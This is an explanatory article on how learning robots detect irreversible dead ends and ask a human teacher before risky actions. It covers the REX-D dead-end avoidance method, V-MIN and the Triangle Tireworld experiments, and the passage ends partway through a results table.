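# How robots learn to avoid irreversible dead ends and ask a human teacher before risky actions

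## Dead ends, learning robots and the ways a person can help

In robotics and automated planning, a dead end is a situation from which a robot can no longer complete its task by any sequence of its own actions. *Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2014) introduces the problem with the example of a robot arm assembling an industrial test piece. The arm picks up a round peg with a poor grip, and the peg slips, rolls across the table and stops out of reach. The front plate of the piece needs every peg in place, so the robot cannot finish the assembly.

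Such accidents matter most for robots that learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, because a learning robot is bound to make mistakes and some physical mistakes are permanent. Even a harmless attempt uses time, equipment, energy and often the effort of a person who supervises the robot or resets the scene, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*. Researchers have tried two remedies. The robot can use its earlier failures to recognise a plan that is likely to end badly and look for another, or it can ask a person for help. The Barcelona group of Martínez, Alenyà and Torras combined the two. In their 2015 version, *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning*, the robot first looks for a safe alternative plan and asks a teacher only if it finds none.

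### A plate, a cup and a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm has to take one plate and one cup from a table to the kitchen. Martínez Martínez (2016) gave a real arm a slightly larger task of this kind in *Learning relational models with human interaction for planning in robotics*, the doctoral thesis from the Barcelona work.

The state is the list of facts true at a given moment, such as that the plate and cup are on the table and nothing is broken. An action is something the robot can do, such as putting the cup on the plate. The model is the robot's learned description of what each action does, with probabilities. To use invented numbers, it might include a 70% chance that a plate set down on a cup stays there and a 30% chance that it falls and breaks. The planner is the program that searches the model for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for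 every state.

The reward is a numerical score for what happens. In the thesis, clearing the table added 5 points, each stacking action subtracted 0.05, each stack carried to the kitchen subtracted 1, and each broken object subtracted 5. Carrying the plate and the cup separately scores 5 − 2 = 3, while putting the cup on the plate first scores 5 − 0.05 − 1 = 3.95. Stacking therefore scores higher, but a single breakage loses more points than the whole job can earn.

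Researchers usually model this kind of problem as a Markov decision process (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) discounts later rewards. The value of a policy π is V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) | s₀ = s], the expected total discounted reward from s onwards, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest value. In the Barcelona work, the robot knows R from the start and has to learn T.

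### Dead ends, irreversible states and gaps in the model

*The FF Planning System* (2011), which describes a program that plans by searching forward from the present state, defines a dead end as a state that the robot can reach from the start but from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Whether a state is a dead end therefore depends on the goal. A peg out of reach creates a dead end when the task is assembly, but not when the robot only has to clear the table. The same paper proves that deciding whether a task contains any dead ends is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

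An irreversible state is one from which the robot cannot get back to where it started without outside help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an arm that pushes an object off the table. If the task was solvable at the start, every dead end is also irreversible, since a robot that could return to the start could carry out a working plan from there. But an irreversible state need not be a dead end. A robot whose task is to drop an empty bottle down a recycling chute can never get the bottle back, but it has completed the task. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) has a more abstract example, a touring problem in which no move can make a visited place unvisited, yet none of the moves prevents the tour from being finished.

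A robot that confuses the two and avoids everything irreversible will not drop the bottle. Xie and colleagues get around this problem by assuming that the best policy stays among states the robot can undo. This also lets the robot practise the task repeatedly without somebody restoring the scene after every success.

Other states only look like dead ends. In one of the thesis's assembly tests, the separator, which has to go in after the pegs, was already in place at the start, and no pegs were. The pegs would not fit around it, and the robot had not yet learned any action for removing a part. Its planner could find no way to the goal, but one new action, removing the separator, made the task solvable.

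The robot can't distinguish this case from the lost peg, because its planner finds no plan in either. Martínez and colleagues have the robot ask the teacher for a demonstration. The teacher shows the missing action if the model lacks one, or confirms the dead end if nothing can help. An incomplete model can also make a state dangerous even when it has a way out. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that is certain a way back exists but does not know which of two actions begins it. They count entering such a state as unsafe.

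### Why trial and error repeats the mistake

A learning robot divides its actions between exploration, which means trying an action to find out what it does, and exploitation, which means taking the best action according to its current model. Too little exploration leaves the model poor, and too much wastes time on actions that don't help. A common way to balance the two is to set an exploration threshold, a fixed number of times the robot should try each kind of action. Until it reaches that number, the robot treats the action's effects as unknown and seeks the action out. After that, it relies on its model.

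Exploration works well when the robot can eventually recover from any mistake. An environment with this property is called ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the guarantees of most exploration methods depend on ergodicity, but that most physical systems aren't ergodic because they would break before the robot had explored enough. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also found that most exploration methods don't account for risk.

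Without ergodicity, counting leads to repeated accidents. After losing the first peg, the robot has one observation of a bad grip. With a threshold of three, the action still counts as unknown and so remains attractive, and the robot may lose two more pegs before it stops exploring that action. If it also keeps separate counts for every peg and every position on the table, it repeats these losses for each one.

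A dead end also stops a robot from gaining experience it can learn from. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulation with two pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each task was to put one object on another. One of the models, SpatialVLA, learned to succeed 65% of the time when the scene was reset to a fresh layout before every task, but only 2% of the time when it was reset every 32 tasks. Part of the drop came from the arm starting each task in an unfamiliar pose, but objects also drifted apart and eventually out of reach, after which every attempt failed and there was nothing left to learn from.

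Learning from fewer trials makes a robot more likely to mistake a risky action for a safe one. Suppose a plate falls off a cup three times in ten. If the robot treats an action as known after two trials, the chance that both go well is 0.7 × 0.7, or about one half, and the robot then records the action as harmless. Requiring ten trials lowers that chance to about 3%, but the robot breaks three plates on average.

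The other effect is that the robot never tries some actions. The Barcelona algorithm, REX-D, pools its experience across similar objects, so what it learns about one peg applies to all of them. Martínez Martínez notes that the robot may therefore skip the combinations of state and action that the best policy needs. While all the pegs stand upright, an action that sets a fallen peg upright is useless, so the robot doesn't learn it. When a peg later lies on its side, the robot's model already contains one way to place it that works some of the time. The planner can therefore produce a plan, and nothing prompts the robot to look for a better one.

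Better exploration cannot fully remove the difficulty. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves negative results for very general learners in worlds where mistakes cannot be undone. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. Somebody has to tell or show the robot what it has not experienced.

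### Confirmation, demonstration, reset and label

A confirmation is the teacher's yes or no to an action the robot proposes, given before the robot acts. Answering takes a moment, but the teacher must first look up from other work and understand the scene. If the teacher approves an action by mistake, the whole task can fail.

In a demonstration, the teacher shows the robot which action to take and how. This is the only kind of help that can add an action the robot did not have. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) ranks demonstrations as the most informative and most expensive type of query. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) assumes, rather than measures, these costs: 10 units when the robot does a job, 20 when it asks a person for a preference, 80 when the person does the job, and 50, 100 or 200 for teaching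 a skill, depending on how easily the person can teach. With these figures, a lesson from a novice costs more than doing two jobs by hand, but the savings exceed that cost by the third job the robot takes over.

How many demonstrations a robot needs depends heavily on how it learns. The Barcelona robot plans with named actions, so one demonstration can give it a new one. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) used 43 demonstrations to train a neural network on a single movement, taking a cube from a table and putting it into a tray. The quality of the demonstrations matters too. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on human demonstrations that never reached the goal. Two methods that pushed the robot to copy the demonstrated movements ended with success rates of 0 to 17%, while a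 method that used the demonstrations only as indirect guidance reached 83 to 100%.

Some teachers step in unasked and take over the controls while the robot is acting, in effect giving a demonstration that starts in the middle of a failure. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot in this way. For every participant, interventions were less efficient than ordinary demonstrations, measured against the length of the best possible movement, and only 52 to 70% of the corrections improved on what the robot was about to do. The person must also keep watching, which a robot that asks for help is meant to avoid.

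In a reset, a person puts the scene back into a state from which the robot can continue. This undoes the damage but doesn't by itself teach the robot anything. It also requires somebody in the room, and the time it takes is easy to overlook. *Mulligan* (2026) reports robot times that exclude resets and operator pauses, and on its cable-routing task the real session lasted about three times as long as the recorded movements. Resets do help when the robot is truly stuck. When Wu and colleagues added a reset for every scene with an object off the table or out of reach, success rose from 14% to 64%. Training the robot to tidy up after itself did not help, partly because it could get stuck while learning to tidy.

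A label is a person's judgement on a state the robot has already visited, such as whether the robot could have undone it. Xie and colleagues collect these labels in batches, when a person is resetting the scene anyway. The person doesn't need to handle the robot or react quickly to give a label. Labels come too late to prevent the accident they describe, but they help the robot learn to recognise the next one.

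### Four questions for comparing methods

Methods for avoiding dead ends differ in their mathematics, their robots and their vocabulary. They become comparable through four questions.

1. How does the robot recognise danger? It may trace an old failure to a fact such as "the cup is broken", learn from labelled states, or measure how unfamiliar the present state is.
2. What counts as a safe alternative? For the Barcelona group it is another plan that reaches the goal at an acceptable risk. Moldovan and Abbeel ask instead that the robot be able to return home with at least a chosen probability, whenever someone recalls it.
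3. What triggers a request to a person? It can be the lack of any plan, an estimated risk above some limit, or simply a run of failures.
4. What does the caution cost, in learning speed and in the teacher's time?

Telrandhe and Sharma turn the last question into a formula. They score each attempt by what the robot gains from it minus a weighted sum of seconds, joint movement and calls for human help. If calls have no weight, the robot has no reason to keep trying alone; if they have too much, it keeps failing at up to 48 seconds an attempt. They have not yet run the scheduler that uses this score, but they have compared two simpler rules over 51 minutes of robot time. One called a person only when the cube was out of reach. The other also called after two failures in a row, and it needed twice as many calls per success. However, most of its extra human time went on cubes that the arm had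 knocked out of reach, rather than on the calls after repeated failures. With only five sessions in all, the comparison is suggestive at most.

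## A method that traces failures to their causes, replans, and then asks

In 2014 and 2015, the Barcelona group published two versions of a safety method built on REX-D. With REX-D, the robot requests a demonstration when it finds no plan, but not when it has a plan that often fails. With the safety method, the robot also turns to the teacher when it has a plan but an earlier accident suggests that the plan may end badly.

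### Rules with probabilities

The robot's model is a set of rules. Each rule describes what one action does under certain conditions, in terms of literals, which are single facts about the state or their negations. The plate-and-cup example, with the same invented probabilities, becomes this rule:

- Action: put X on Y.
- Preconditions: X is a plate, Y is a cup, and nothing stands on Y.
- Effects: with probability 0.7, X stands on Y; with probability 0.3, X is broken.

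X and Y are variables, so the rule covers any plate and any cup. One action may need several rules, since a plate behaves differently on a cup than on another plate. Their preconditions never overlap, so exactly one rule applies to any action in any state. Each rule has a "noise effect" that covers outcomes too rare or too complicated to describe, and the probabilities of all the rule's effects add up to 1.

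The robot derives the rules from its experiences, each of which records the state before an action, the action and the state after it. It uses a learning program by Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), described in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, which looks for the rule set Γ with the highest score:

S(Γ) = Σ log P(s′ | s, a, r) − α Σ PEN(r)

The first sum runs over all experiences and is higher when the rules make what happened more probable. The second runs over the rules and penalises complicated ones, and α sets the balance between the two. Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so the program improves its rules step by step and may stop at a local optimum.

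Pasula and colleagues tested the program on randomly generated states, arranged so that the action could change something in about half of them. They point out that this does not address the problems of an agent that has to gather its own data by exploring. The Barcelona robot is such an agent, and it learns less about accidents the more it avoids them.

### When REX-D explores, plans or asks

To decide whether it knows enough, the robot uses a count from REX, an earlier algorithm by Lang, Toussaint and Kersting (2012), in *Exploration in Relational Domains for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*:

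k(s, a) = Σ |E(r)| · I(r = r₍s,a₎)

Here r₍s,a₎ is the rule that covers action a in state s, |E(r)| is the number of past experiences that fall under rule r, and I equals 1 for the matching rule and 0 for all others. Suppose the robot has put plate 1 on cup 1 and plate 2 on cup 3. Its count for putting plate 5 on cup 2 is already 2, although it has never touched plate 5 or cup 2. A state is known when the count for every action the robot has learned reaches the exploration threshold ζ in that state. The group set ζ to 2 or 3 from experience, because theory gives no value for a learner that takes shortcuts.

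REX-D then repeats four steps:

1. The robot relearns its rules from all its experiences.
2. If any action's count in the present state is below ζ, the robot performs the action with the lowest count.
3. Otherwise it plans, and if it finds a plan it performs the first action.
4. If it finds no plan, it requests a demonstration and records the result as a further experience.

At the fourth step, REX would go back to exploring, but REX-D asks the teacher, partly because the robot may not have the action it needs at all. *Active Learning of Manipulation Sequences* (Martínez, Alenyà and colleagues, 2014) introduced the algorithm with a robot that starts with no actions and must ask for its first.

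A demonstration helps so much because the robot learns very little from failed attempts. Suppose a robot can open a box only if two parts, X and Y, are connected in the right way. If the possible conditions are "connected", which relates two parts, and "on", which concerns one, there are 2² + 2¹ = 6 facts that might matter. Each may need to be true or false, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In the worst case the robot finds the right one last, and none of the 63 failures shows which condition was missing. After one success, the robot knows that every precondition was satisfied in that state. It can then change one fact at a time and see whether the action still works, which takes at most six more trials. With n possible facts, the worst case falls from 2ⁿ trials to n, though real tasks need far fewer.

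In *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations* (2015), Martínez, Alenyà and Torras reported that demonstrations and an analysis of the rules cut exploration by up to 60% in some tasks and raised the success rate by 35% in others. In one simulated puzzle where blocks can explode and destroy whatever is under them, REX needed about 120 more exploratory actions than REX-D. The teacher gave between five and seven demonstrations, none after the fifth episode.

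To save the teacher's time, an extended version of REX-D looks for a different set of rules that fits past experience about equally well and allows a plan before it asks for help. It also first completes whatever parts of the task it already knows how to do. Both measures reduced the number of demonstrations in the exploding-blocks puzzle, but the resulting plans sometimes led to dead ends. A demonstration would have avoided these because the teacher shows the best action.

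### From a failed plan to a dangerous literal

Martínez and colleagues describe how the robot, once trained, can also watch a person do the task and report a dead end as soon as its planner finds no way to the goal. During learning, the robot leaves that judgement to the teacher. Once the teacher confirms a dead end, the robot looks for the cause.

The method uses planning excuses, an idea from *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010). An excuse is meant to explain why a planner finds no plan, whether the task is impossible or somebody has described it wrongly. It is a change to the starting situation that would make the task solvable, written as a pair ϕ = ⟨C_ϕ, s_ϕ⟩, where C_ϕ is the new set of objects and s_ϕ is the new initial state.

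Many changes would work, so the definition narrows them down. An acceptable excuse changes no more than necessary. A good excuse is an acceptable one whose changes would not follow from any other acceptable excuse, and a perfect excuse is the good one with the lowest cost. In the example of the peg that rolled out of reach, the robot could finish if the hole were already filled or if the peg were within reach, and each excuse changes one fact. But a robot with the peg in reach could fill the hole itself, so only the excuse about the peg is good.

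Testing every possible change would take too long, so the program works backwards from the goal through a graph of which facts depend on which. It keeps mainly the facts that the robot cannot bring about from the present state, and the planner tests those. Göbelbecker and colleagues report that this finds excuses in reasonable time in practical settings. They designed the method for actions whose outcomes are certain, so the Barcelona group adapted it to ignore low-probability effects when building the graph.

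REX-D already used excuses to guide the teacher. If the excuse is a tyre that isn't flat, the robot reports that it does not know how to get rid of a flat tyre, and the teacher can demonstrate a tyre change. If the excuse is an unbroken table and nobody can repair it, the teacher signals a dead end.

The safety method reuses the excuse to prevent the next accident. The robot compares the present state s with the excuse state s_ϕ and treats the facts that differ between them, D_ϕ = s △ s_ϕ, as the dangerous literals. It stores each one in a library with an acceptable risk, which starts at 0.

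Next, it marks a rule as dangerous if any of the rule's effects is a dangerous literal, and it repeats this whenever it relearns the rules. If a spare cup later falls off a spoon and breaks, the robot can mark the rule for putting cups on spoons as dangerous too, even though the broken cup didn't harm the task.

The robot limits its exploration of marked rules. For each dangerous literal, it adds up the probabilities of all the rule's effects that contain the literal, and it explores the rule only if the sum is below the acceptable risk. While that risk is 0, the robot doesn't explore any rule that can produce the literal. In the 2014 version, Martínez and colleagues get the same result by treating all dangerous rules as already known.

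### Checking a risky action before taking it

The robot may still use a marked rule in a plan, since the rule's effects do not create a dead end in every task. When the next planned action falls under a marked rule, the robot therefore tests the action in the present state:

1. For each possible effect, it works out the resulting state and runs the planner from there.
2. If the planner finds no plan, the robot adds the probability of that effect to the expected risk of each dangerous literal in it.
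3. If the expected risk of any literal exceeds its acceptable risk, the robot plans again without the rule.
4. If this produces a new plan, the robot checks that plan in the same way.
5. If no plan is left, the robot tells the teacher which action it originally intended. The teacher either confirms it or demonstrates a safer one.

After a confirmation, the acceptable risk becomes max(d, d′ + ε), where d is the old acceptable risk, d′ is the risk the robot has just calculated and ε is a small margin. Some tasks carry unavoidable risk, and without this update the robot would ask the same question every time. After a demonstration, the acceptable risk stays the same, but the robot has a new action and may not need to ask next time.

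In the 2014 version, the robot adds up the probability of a dead end and, if the total is above a limit, asks the teacher at once without replanning. Martínez and colleagues store this limit for each rule, not for each literal. *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning*, the 2015 version, has the robot search for a safe alternative before asking.

Replanning lets the robot avoid asking the teacher about problems it can solve alone. It requires one extra planner run for each effect and another for each alternative, but Martínez and colleagues note that a robot takes several seconds or even minutes to perform a single high-level action, which leaves time for the computation. The greater drawback is that a robot that finds a safe but clumsy plan will keep using it without asking for help, even though the teacher might have shown it a better action that it does not know. With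 the group's later algorithm, V-MIN, the robot instead requests help whenever the value of its best available plan is below a threshold set by the teacher.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot has to send a plate and a cup to the kitchen without breaking them, on a trolley with room for only one stack. All the numbers in this example are invented.

On the first day the robot puts the plate on the cup, and the plate falls and breaks. The planner finds no plan, and the teacher confirms that this is a dead end. The smallest change that would make the task solvable is for the plate to be unbroken, so the robot adds "the plate is broken" to the library with an acceptable risk of 0. It also marks the rule for putting plates on cups, which it estimates will break the plate with probability 0.3.

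The next day there are a new plate and a new cup, and the planner again proposes putting the plate on the cup. The robot simulates both effects:

| Effect | Probability | Is there a plan from there? | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plate stands on the cup | 0.7 | Yes: move the stack to the trolley | 0 |
| The plate is broken | 0.3 | No | 0.3 |

The expected risk of 0.3 is above 0, so the robot plans again without the rule. It finds that it can put the cup on the plate instead, which has no dangerous effects, and does so without asking the teacher.

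On the third day, the cup is too wide for the gripper. The robot can't lift it onto the plate and replanning finds no other plan, so the robot now asks the teacher whether it should put the plate on the cup. The plates are cheap and the teacher is busy, so the answer is yes. With a margin of 0.01, the acceptable risk of breaking a plate rises to max(0, 0.3 + 0.01) = 0.31.

On the fourth day the cup is an ordinary one again, and the planner proposes putting the plate on it. The robot calculates a risk of 0.3 and goes ahead without looking for the safer order it used on the second day, because it replans only when the risk is above the limit of 0.31. The planner takes probabilities into account and may choose the safer order anyway, but the check no longer triggers a search for it.

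### What the teacher's yes permits

The teacher approved one action when there was no alternative, but the library records a much broader permission to break plates with a probability of up to 0.31. This permission applies to every rule that can break a plate, including rules the robot has never asked about. It also applies during exploration. The rule for putting plates on cups has a total probability of 0.3 of breaking a plate, which is now below the limit, so the robot may put plates on cups just to learn more about what happens. The 2014 version, which has a separate limit for each rule, would at least have restricted the permission to putting plates on cups.

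The method cannot withdraw permission, because the update can only raise the acceptable risk. A new dead end adds a literal to the library only if that literal is not already there, so a plate that breaks after the teacher says yes does not reset that literal's acceptable risk to 0. If further accidents push the estimate above 0.31, the robot will check for alternatives and may ask again, but another yes would raise the limit further.

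The limit also does not cover the task as a whole. If the robot puts five plates on five cups, each with a 0.3 chance of breaking, no single action exceeds the acceptable risk, but the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Letting each permission expire at the end of a task, or tying it to the situation in which the teacher gave it, would solve part of this problem, but the robot would have to ask more questions.

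The teacher may also not know how large the risk is. Martínez and colleagues say the robot tells the teacher which action it intends to take when it asks for confirmation, but they do not mention it giving the estimated probability of a dead end.

Even if the teacher had that number, it could be badly wrong. With a threshold of three, a robot may have seen one of three plates break, which gives an estimate of 33%. A standard 95% confidence interval for one failure in three attempts is about 1% to 91%. The robot then stops exploring the rule, so the estimate doesn't improve until a plan or a demonstration uses the action again, even though these are the actions whose risk the robot most needs to know.

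### What the check can miss

According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, the method "guarantees the safety of planned actions". This guarantee can hold only relative to the learned rules and up to the risk the teacher has accepted. In the group's table-clearing test, objects still broke in some runs.

Some dangers never enter the library. If a plate rarely breaks, the learner may choose a simpler rule that leaves the breakage in the noise effect. The rule then doesn't list "broken" among its effects, so the robot doesn't mark it. The robot also can't simulate the noise effect, because that effect doesn't specify what happens.

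An incomplete model also causes false alarms. If the robot has not yet learned to pick up a fallen cup, a fallen cup looks like a dead end in the simulation. After a real failure, the teacher would correct this by demonstrating the missing action, but nobody reviews simulated failures, so the robot takes a detour or asks an unnecessary question.

Leaving out a whole rule also removes its harmless uses. For example, a plan might start with the robot setting a spare plate down on a cup to make room. The task doesn't need the spare plate, so it wouldn't matter if it broke. But if the robot has just rejected the same rule for a plate it does need, it plans without the rule and can't find this plan. It then asks the teacher to approve a risk it could have avoided, and if the teacher says yes, the robot will treat that risk as acceptable from then on.

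Blaming single facts is a simplification too. A car with a flat tyre and no spare is stuck because of both facts together, and changing either one would let it drive on. Each excuse changes only one fact, and the two excuses lead to different precautions. If the robot blames the flat tyre, it marks driving, which causes punctures, but if it blames the missing spare, it marks changing a tyre, which uses up the spare. The simulation partly makes up for this by testing the complete state that would follow, but the robot runs it only for rules it has already marked. *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* instead learns descriptions of whole dead-end situations, general enough to apply to states and problems that the robot has not met.

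The method also relies on the teacher being right. Martínez and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the best policy, though they say weaker demonstrations also work as long as they reach the goal, because the robot keeps asking and exploring until it succeeds. This does not remedy a mistaken confirmation. In the repeated trials behind their REX-D statistics, the teacher was a program that planned with the correct rules, and the group argued that a person would have given the same results. People are less reliable than such a program, as the supervisors' corrections in *Q-OIL* showed.

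Finally, the robot has to see everything that matters. In the real assembly set-up, the vision system had to recognise every part perfectly, and it needed at least two cameras to follow the parts while a hand or gripper covered them. If a cup has a hairline crack that the state doesn't record, no excuse can include it, and the robot will attribute the failure to something else or find no cause at all. Martínez and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They say the robot would have to consider causes it has not observed and use a planner that can work with an uncertain state.

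### Asking before the first accident

The library is empty and the robot marks no rules until something has gone wrong. The robot therefore has to break a plate before the method can protect other plates. A broken plate is a minor loss, but a robot helicopter's first accident may destroy it.

In a later system from the same institute, the robot asks earlier. *User Interactions and Negative Examples to Improve the Learning of Semantic Rules*, by Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues, presents INPRO2, which lets a therapist teach a robot board exercises for people with cognitive impairments. The therapist moves numbered or lettered tokens on a five-by-four board. The robot works out the rules of the exercise by merging similar moves, and it sometimes merges too much. In one exercise, odd numbers may move only sideways and even numbers only upwards, one square at a time. After a few moves,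 the robot concluded that any token could go to any empty square.

The robot noticed the problem because its rules allowed a much shorter way to the goal than the one the therapist was showing. It asked whether token 113 could have gone straight to its final square, and the therapist said no. The robot then split the merged rule in two and learned the exercise correctly, without making a forbidden move.

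INPRO2 looks for such shortcuts, and when it finds none it occasionally asks about another move anyway. In 1,000 simulated lessons for each exercise, Suárez-Hernández and colleagues compared this strategy with asking no questions and with asking about a random move whenever possible. The figures are average numbers of demonstrated moves and questions before the robot had learned the exercise:

| Exercise | No questions | Shortcut strategy | Random question whenever possible |
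|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling a word | Never learned | 15 moves, 2 questions | 10 moves, 8 questions |
| Odd and even numbers | Never learned | 7 moves, 1 question | 7 moves, 5 questions |
| Capturing tokens, as in Pac-Man | 18 moves, 0 questions | 18 moves, 3 questions | 18 moves, 16 questions |

A well-chosen question can save the teacher work. In the odd-and-even exercise, one such question was as useful as five random ones. In the spelling exercise, the wrong rule offered no shortcut, so the robot had little information to work with, and asking more often replaced five demonstrations with six questions. In the capturing exercise, the questions did not help. Suárez-Hernández and colleagues, in *Proactive Learning of Cognitive Exercises with a Social Robot*, planned a user study to find out whether people would rather answer a question or demonstrate another move.

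The same idea could help a robot that handles plates. If a teacher always puts the cup on the plate, even though the reverse would be quicker, the robot could ask why before trying the quicker way. But INPRO2 treats moves as either legal or illegal, and one "no" rules a move out for good. Putting the plate on the cup fits neither category if the plate stays on seven times in ten. The teacher would have to judge how likely the plate is to fall and how much that matters, without having seen it fall.

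## The method tested on a driving puzzle with flat tyres

Triangle Tireworld is a planning puzzle in which a car must drive from one town to another and may get a flat tyre on any move. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux introduced it in 2007, and the international planning competitions of 2008 and 2014 used it. The towns form a triangle, with the start and the goal at two of its corners. According to *Action Schema Networks* (2017), the most reliable route is the longest one, along the outside edge.

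Martínez and colleagues tested their method on the smallest competition problem, which has six towns, and set the chance of a flat at 35% per move. The direct road from start to goal passes through one town, which has no spare tyre. The long way round passes through three towns, each with a spare. The car can drive to a neighbouring town, load a spare if the town has one, or change a tyre. It cannot drive on a flat.

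On the short road, only a flat in the middle town matters, since a car that gets a flat on reaching the goal has still arrived. The car therefore reaches the goal 65% of the time. With three such towns in a row, it would do so only 0.65³, or 27%, of the time. On the long road the car always arrives, but it needs four moves instead of two, plus two actions for every flat. The average is 4 + 3 × 0.35 × 2, or about six actions.

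### How a learner gets stuck on the short road

The REX-D robot counts its experience separately for each rule. A single rule can cover driving on any road, so with an exploration threshold of 2, the robot soon treats driving as known. Whether it learns to change a tyre depends on luck. If the car gets a flat in a town with a spare, the planner finds no plan and the robot asks the teacher, who shows it the missing actions. If the car gets a flat in the middle town, the teacher can only confirm a dead end. The car has a 27% chance of not getting a flat as it passes through the three towns with spares, and then the robot learns nothing about tyres.

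The short road looks best to such a robot because its model contains no way to recover from a flat. It expects to succeed 65% of the time on the short road and 27% of the time on the long one. It has a plan, so it doesn't ask for help. It strands the car on about one journey in three, always in the middle town, where no teacher can demonstrate a tyre change.

The dead-end method breaks this pattern by marking the rule for driving as dangerous after the first stranding. Before the next drive, the robot simulates a flat, finds no plan from there and calculates a risk of 35%. If one rule covers every road, replanning without it leaves the car no way to move. The puzzle therefore tests asking the teacher much more than finding a safe alternative. The teacher demonstrates a drive to a town with a spare and, when the first flat happens there, teaches the robot to change a tyre. After that, a simulated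 flat on the long road is not a dead end, so the robot has no reason to ask about it.

### Ten more successes in a hundred for one demonstration

Across 2,500 simulated runs, the robot with dead-end avoidance reached the goal 98% of the time after 15 episodes, compared with 88% for REX-D alone. It needed about one extra demonstration on average. With so many runs, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

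The two percentages also give a rough estimate of how many robots still took the short road. If each robot either takes the long road and always arrives, or takes the short road and arrives 65% of the time, a success rate of 88% means about a third of the robots (0.12 / 0.35) never learned the safe route. At 98%, the share is about 6%.

The rule for updating the acceptable risk may account for some of that 6%. Until the robot can change a tyre, it treats a flat on the long road as a dead end too, so it also asks about drives that are safe. If the teacher approves one, the acceptable risk rises to just above 35%. The risk on the short road is also 35%, so the robot may then take that road without asking.

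The simulated teacher always chose the best action, so the experiment did not test what happens when a teacher makes a mistake, such as approving the short road after forgetting that the middle town has no spare. It also counted only demonstrations, not confirmations, as teacher effort.

The smallest problem also doesn't show whether the method would work on larger maps. The safety check relies on repeated planning, and Tireworld soon becomes too hard for many planners as the maps grow. *ASNets* (2019) reports that standard probabilistic planners succeeded, at best, in all 30 attempts on the sixth problem, 15 on the eighth and one on the tenth.

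*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) trained two kinds of learner on the 2014 version of the puzzle, and both still struggled, reaching the goal only 47 to 58% of the time on the smallest problem. If the chance of a flat is 50%, as in other work on that version, taking only the short road would succeed about as often. Tolpin deliberately kept both learners somewhat random, so these results don't show the best that current methods can do.

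### More exploration, more questions or more failures

A robot could also find the long road by exploring more. It would have to visit towns with a spare seven times to have a 95% chance of at least one flat there, since the chance of no flat in seven visits is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. But the exploration threshold counts drives on all roads together, so it would have to be well above seven to ensure those visits. Each exploratory drive to the middle town would also have a 35% chance of stranding the car. In an earlier comparison over 100 runs, REX, which has no teacher, sometimes became confident in its model before it had learned to fix a tyre.

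Asking is less trouble here. The extra demonstration prevents about one failure in every ten later journeys, so over N journeys it is worthwhile if it is less trouble than N/10 failures. It is clearly worthwhile for a robot that will drive the route hundreds of times, but someone who needs only three or four journeys might reasonably skip it and accept that the car will sometimes get stuck.

### V-MIN: the teacher sets the lowest acceptable value

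REX-D accepts any plan that can reach the goal, so it takes the short road. In *V-MIN*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2015) instead let the teacher set Vmin, the lowest expected value that a plan may have.

They build this standard into the planner itself by adding an imaginary action, "TeacherRequest", which asks for a demonstration and has a value of Vmin. Every rule that the robot has not tried often enough carries the highest possible reward, which encourages exploration. The planner then looks for the most valuable plan:

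- If it can reach something unexplored, the robot explores.
- If a known plan is worth more than Vmin, the robot carries it out.
- Otherwise the request is the best option left, and the robot asks.

The planner is not allowed to combine the request with other actions. Otherwise it could add the value of the request to rewards collected beforehand, and asking would look better than it is.

If reaching the goal in Tireworld is worth 1 point and moves carry no penalty, the short road is worth 0.65, and any Vmin between 0.65 and 1 makes the robot look for a better route. The robot still has to get a flat tyre first, because until then its model gives the short road a value of 1. In 250 runs with an exploration threshold of 3, V-MIN always learned the safe route. It needed 14 exploratory actions and 3.87 demonstrations on average, compared with 2.65 demonstrations for REX-D.

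Martínez and colleagues also estimated that, in theory, V-MIN would need about 4,000 attempts and R-MAX, the exploration method V-MIN builds on, would need over two million. These estimates are very rough because the calculation uses the puzzle's 50 possible facts as the number of states, and 50 facts can describe far more than 50 states.

V-MIN made less difference in Exploding Blocksworld, where exploding blocks can destroy even the table. Over 100 runs on one problem, V-MIN needed 7.08 demonstrations, compared with 5.67 for REX-D, and succeeded only slightly more often. REX-D already did well there, so V-MIN's higher standard left little to improve. REX needed about 250 more exploratory actions than either of them.

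The clearest picture of what quality costs comes from a simulated table-clearing task with three plates, a cup and a fork. The rewards are those of the plate-and-cup example. The fork starts on a plate, so there are four stacks, and carrying them as they are scores about 5 − 4 = 1 point. REX-D does just that. A Vmin of 1.2, 2.2 or 3.2 therefore forces the robot to end with at most three, two or one stacks. In a second experiment, the robot had to learn three versions of the task in turn. The table gives the average total number of demonstrations:

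| Vmin | Most stacks allowed | One task | Three tasks in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
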